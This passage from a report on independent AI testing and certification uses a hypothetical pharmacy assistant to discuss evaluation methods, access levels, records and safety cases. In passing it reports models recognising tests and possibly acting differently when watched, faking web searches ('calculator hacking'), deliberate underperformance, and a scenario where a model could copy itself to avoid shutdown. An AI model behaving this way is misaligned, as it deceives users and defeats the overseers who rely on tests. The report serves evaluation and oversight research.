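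The case for compulsory tests holds even before these problems are solved. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results, despite their limits, among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Tests have already revealed serious failures, such as those that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that evaluators accept poor conditions because companies have all the bargaining power, and that only a legal mandate would change this. A law that guaranteed 20 business days would have helped SecureBio immediately. A mandate would also create steady demand for evaluators, in a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

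Opponents of a quick mandate fear that companies would do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says this is more likely when an organisation is assessed only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A 2021 New York City law provides some evidence. It requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no result that a tool must achieve. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

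This is a stronger argument against certificates than against compulsory tests. A failure is still evidence if the test was short or the evaluator had little access, but a certificate relies on tests that found no failures. Customers who see a government-approved mark on the pharmacy's website may also stop checking doses against the package leaflet, and the same failure rate would then injure more people.

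## What can an assessor do to make test results count for more?

A certificate based on tests that found no failures counts for more if the testers looked for the failures customers would encounter, and if someone else can check their methods. Assessors can base tests on real use, ask for more access to the system, keep fuller records and explain how the results support the verdict. They can also keep measuring the system's behaviour after the product goes on sale.

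### Tests built from real use

Invented test questions differ from the questions customers ask, and a system may recognise them as invented. An assessor can reduce both problems by building tests from real conversations. A TRACE audit needs similar material for its replay.

For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI based coding tests on real use. It took records of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a language model summarise each session as a task. It then ran the tasks in a modified version of Petri, the automated auditing tool. AISI showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

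The same models could easily pick out AISI's sabotage scenarios, in which a model that helps with AI safety research gets a chance to spoil it. Their reasoning often described these tasks as more sensitive than the staff's ordinary work. AISI had removed most of the cues in the environment but not those in the task. The pharmacy should expect the same problem, because even if it made a question about ibuprofen look entirely ordinary, a forged note urging a triple dose would look odd in any setting.

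If no observer could distinguish simulated work from real work with more than 62% accuracy, the rate of a behaviour could still differ by up to 24 percentage points between the two.

In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged one another's transcripts of real use, and the scores depended partly on which model had written the transcript. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. In AISI's comparison, all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Differences in style between the models may therefore have made the two sets easier or harder to tell apart.

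*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method for making forecasts that OpenAI can later check. The researchers had each new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared them with the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models failed on them.

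The simulation did less well at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates had barely moved. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases in 100,000 conversations, and the rate after release was 35.2 in 100,000. If a forecast of 5 dangerous pharmacy conversations in 100,000 were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about 100 in 100,000.

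The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce. They made progress on products that use tools, where a second model imitates the tools' responses. When this model could consult the original conversation, the relevant code and past tool responses, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The new model also continues a conversation that an older model began, and this weakness may be harder to remove. Li and colleagues could still detect the original author's influence after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

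Privacy rules limit what such tests can cover. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. A pharmacy with the same rules would lose every conversation that included a photographed doctor's note, and perhaps those with the most embarrassing questions. Removing identifying details could also remove the age or rare illness that makes a dose dangerous. Such tests can also miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

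Outside assessors rarely have a company's conversations, so OpenAI's researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private data. WildChat is therefore a usable substitute for private data when assessing a general chatbot, but it may be a poor one for a pharmacy's.

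The *Beam Model Technical Report* also used WildChat to represent ordinary use. It compares Beam's remarks about testing in Reflection's safety tests with those in its responses to WildChat prompts, rather than to messages from Beam's own users. Some WildChat users tried to get around the chatbot's rules, so a test could arouse no more suspicion than WildChat prompts but still more than a pharmacy's customers would.

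### What each level of access adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current third-party evaluations as "black-box", meaning the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least this much access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the specific system however it works internally. Their further claim, that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, is too strong for a system that may recognise the audit and behave differently during it.

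*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. Auditors who have a model's weights (its learned numbers) can search for stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study its activations. If they also have the developer's documents, data and internal test results, they can examine how the developer built the system and target their own tests better.

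| Access | What the pharmacy's assessor could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That a failure occurs, and how often in the conversations tried | Why the assistant passed |
| Reasoning traces and logs | Whether it openly considered a test, and what it told real customers | Recognition that it never wrote down |
| Weights and activations | Whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, and whether steering changes the answers | Abilities that no known method brings out |
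| The developer's records | Which tests the developer ran but did not publish | Anything the developer did not record |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that reasoning traces can help an assessor tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit. Without them, test results can mislead. In AISI's case study of sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and GPT-5 never did. Because AISI could read the Claude models' reasoning but not GPT-5's, the zero is only weak evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test.

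Traces don't always make much difference, though. When OpenAI's researchers hid them from the graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error for misbehaviour such as deceiving users rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, and the increase could be due to chance.

Labels for levels of access can confuse readers. In *Expanding External Access*, "grey-box" access includes some view of a model's internals and permission to fine-tune it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the same term means access to logs, standing instructions and records of tool use, with no view of the internals. An assessor should therefore list exactly what they could access. The pharmacy has only the second kind of access because another company built the model, so it can give an assessor its logs but not the weights.

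How much access to the weights matters depends on the claim. An assessor who wants to know how often customers get bad advice would probably learn more from a random sample of the pharmacy's logs than from the weights. But the assessor needs the supplier's help to support a claim that the assistant can't explain a fatal overdose, because fine-tuning is among the best ways to bring out a hidden ability.

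Developers may refuse such help to protect trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two arrangements that reduce the risk of exposing them. Auditors can study sensitive material in an isolated environment, called a "clean room". Confidential information can also be limited to a "clean team", whose members take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

### Records that let someone check the verdict

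An assessor with full access still can't check a result if nobody kept the evidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring whether a test's records would let an outsider reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. A program checks the records for 12 items, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it could use, the raw messages and the identity of the grader. Each item counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the score is the average.

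Solozobov scored four existing records: two public records of AI agents at work, a log from AISI's testing software, and an invented example. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, with the invented example highest, and the program classified none of the records as sufficient for a decision. The three real records included a model's name but not its exact version. None of the four met the conditions for rerunning the decision with something changed.

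Solozobov also compared two invented records of the same exchange about a bill. The reported outcome was success in both, but the less detailed record scored 0.542 and the more detailed one 0.667. A reader who saw only the outcome would have treated them as equally good evidence.

Four records are too few to show how common such gaps are, and Solozobov chose the required items without testing whether they are the right ones. A complete record can also contain a wrong verdict. The score is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of quality, especially since the program lists the most serious gaps separately.

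Reflection's tests of Beam show why full transcripts are worth keeping. The company ran 320 simulated audits per model for behaviours such as resisting shutdown. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere to avoid being cut off before it finished a job. Several comparison models scored zero, but the transcripts showed that these good scores were accidental, because the models had not detected that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

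Reflection also dropped audits its judge marked as faulty, including those in which the model seemed to recognise a test. Dropping them may be reasonable, but readers need to know how many it dropped. The pharmacy should keep every test conversation, even the discarded ones, as well as the grading instructions, each grader's verdict and the exact version of everything the assistant used.

### Where a test result fits in a safety case

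A safety case starts with a claim, and an argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

The pharmacy might claim that fewer than 1 in 100 conversations with adult customers will contain dangerous advice. Its argument could have four parts:

- The dose blocker stops every answer above the licensed maximum. An engineer's check of the code supports this.
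- Other dangerous advice appears in fewer than 1 in 100 test conversations. The 1,000 clean conversations support this.
- The assistant treats customers as it treats testers. Replays of real conversations would support this.
- The pharmacy will notice if any of this changes. A plan for monitoring would support this.

The 1,000 conversations directly support only the part of the argument about how the assistant behaves in tests. If it treats customers differently from testers, the whole argument fails, however many more test conversations go well. Other doubts concern the test itself, such as whether the graders know about grapefruit juice, or whether the assistant ignored forged notes only because it couldn't read them. The assessor can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim or record the doubt as a remaining risk.

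Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft supports her criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

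Defenders of safety cases reply that the search for doubts should be part of the method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called Assurance 2.0, which requires a negative view of the case as well as a positive one, and an account of the remaining risk. This answers the criticism only if the people looking for doubts want to find them. The review of DeepMind's safety case suggests that outsiders can help. DeepMind had acknowledged several weaknesses, but only outside reviewers pointed out that its 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three.

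Barrett and his co-authors argue that a well-written safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but an AI can now write a coherent-looking argument that nobody understands. They propose that whoever decides on a launch should state what they understand and take tests of whether they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They have applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to a published argument about AI catastrophe, but nobody has yet taken the tests.

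They also note that developers of frontier models don't give customers a safety case for the model as a component. An aircraft maker can ask an engine supplier for evidence about the engine, but the pharmacy would itself have to gather most of the evidence about its supplier's model.

### Launching in stages and watching for failures

The pharmacy could first have the assistant draft replies to real customers, with pharmacists checking each one before it is sent. If they found no dangerous draft in 3,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 1,000. At two minutes per conversation, the checking would take about 100 hours. This test uses real questions, and the pharmacists can stop the bad answers they recognise. The estimate applies to later use only if later customers resemble the first ones and the assistant behaves the same when no pharmacist is checking.

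At this stage, the pharmacy should count what the assistant tried to do as well as what reached customers. In an experiment by Reflection, for example, Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office. Andon Labs, which organises such trials, caps spending and requires human approval for bank transfers. Because these controls limit the damage Beam can do, Reflection records attempted actions as well as outcomes.

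After the full launch, pharmacists could grade 300 random conversations a week. If an update raised the rate of dangerous advice to 1 in 100, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week. If it raised the rate to only 1 in 1,000, they would need ten weeks to have the same chance.

Complaints and incident reports can come from any conversation, so they may reveal failures that a sample misses. But a customer who takes the wrong dose may never connect the harm with the assistant, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. The new UN rules will require carmakers to report how driverless cars perform. The AI Act gives makers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident in most cases, and up to 10 days if someone has died.

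After an incident, an outside regulator typically starts with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The pharmacy should therefore make its supplier agree in advance to preserve the exact model that customers used, because otherwise nobody may be able to reproduce the failure.

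### Changes that end or suspend a certificate

A certificate for an AI product should state which changes to the product affect the certificate, because the maker can alter the product in minutes. The pharmacy's certifier could use rules like these.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the model | It ends, and a new one requires a full assessment |
| The pharmacy rewrites the standing instructions | The certifier suspends it until the new version passes a test on fresh conversations |
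| The assistant gets a new tool or source | The certifier suspends it until testers have checked the new answers and tried hidden instructions in the new material |
| A regulator changes the licence of a medicine | It no longer covers that medicine until testers have checked the new advice |
| The pharmacy opens the service to a new group of customers | It does not cover them until the test includes conversations like theirs |
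| The pharmacy changes the grader | It remains valid, but the new grader must regrade old conversations before anyone compares the rates |

Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, which is a reason for a strict rule on instructions. But if every edit requires 1,000 new conversations and 33 hours of grading, the pharmacy may put off useful repairs. The certifier could let the pharmacy immediately stop the system from answering questions on a dangerous subject, and test the permanent repair later.

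### The pharmacy's certificate, written twice

The pharmacy's marketing department might want the certificate to say, "Independent experts have certified our assistant as safe. It gave no dangerous advice in 1,000 tests." The second sentence is true, but it doesn't show that the assistant is safe. Customers also can't tell which version the experts tested, what they counted as dangerous or how long the result will hold.

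A certificate that stayed within the evidence could read as follows, with invented details.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version | This certificate covers version 1.4 of the assistant, with the supplier's model of 3 August 2026, standing instructions no. 12 and source list no. 5. |
| Scope | It covers typed questions in English from adults about their own licensed medicines. It does not cover photographs, children's doses or deliberate attempts to obtain harmful information. |
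| Result | Our test team wrote and held 1,000 separate conversations within this scope. Two pharmacists read every answer and found no dangerous advice under the attached definition. |
| Bound | If the outcomes are independent, we are 95% confident that these pharmacists would find dangerous advice in no more than 3 in 1,000 conversations of this kind. We have not measured the rate among customers. |
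| Conditions | The dose blocker must stay on. Pharmacists must grade 300 random customer conversations a week, and the pharmacy must report any dangerous answer to us within two days. |
| Expiry | The certificate ends after six months, or earlier if the model changes. We will suspend it if the instructions or sources change, or if a weekly sample contains four or more dangerous conversations. |

The threshold of four allows for chance variation. If the true rate among customers were 3 in 1,000, a weekly sample of 300 would contain four or more dangerous conversations only about once in 75 weeks.

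The line admitting that nobody has measured the rate among customers is the least attractive one for the pharmacy. If 3,000 supervised conversations produced no dangerous drafts, the certifier could replace that line. It could then state with 95% confidence that the assistant drafted dangerous advice in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations with customers like those in the trial, while pharmacists were checking its replies.
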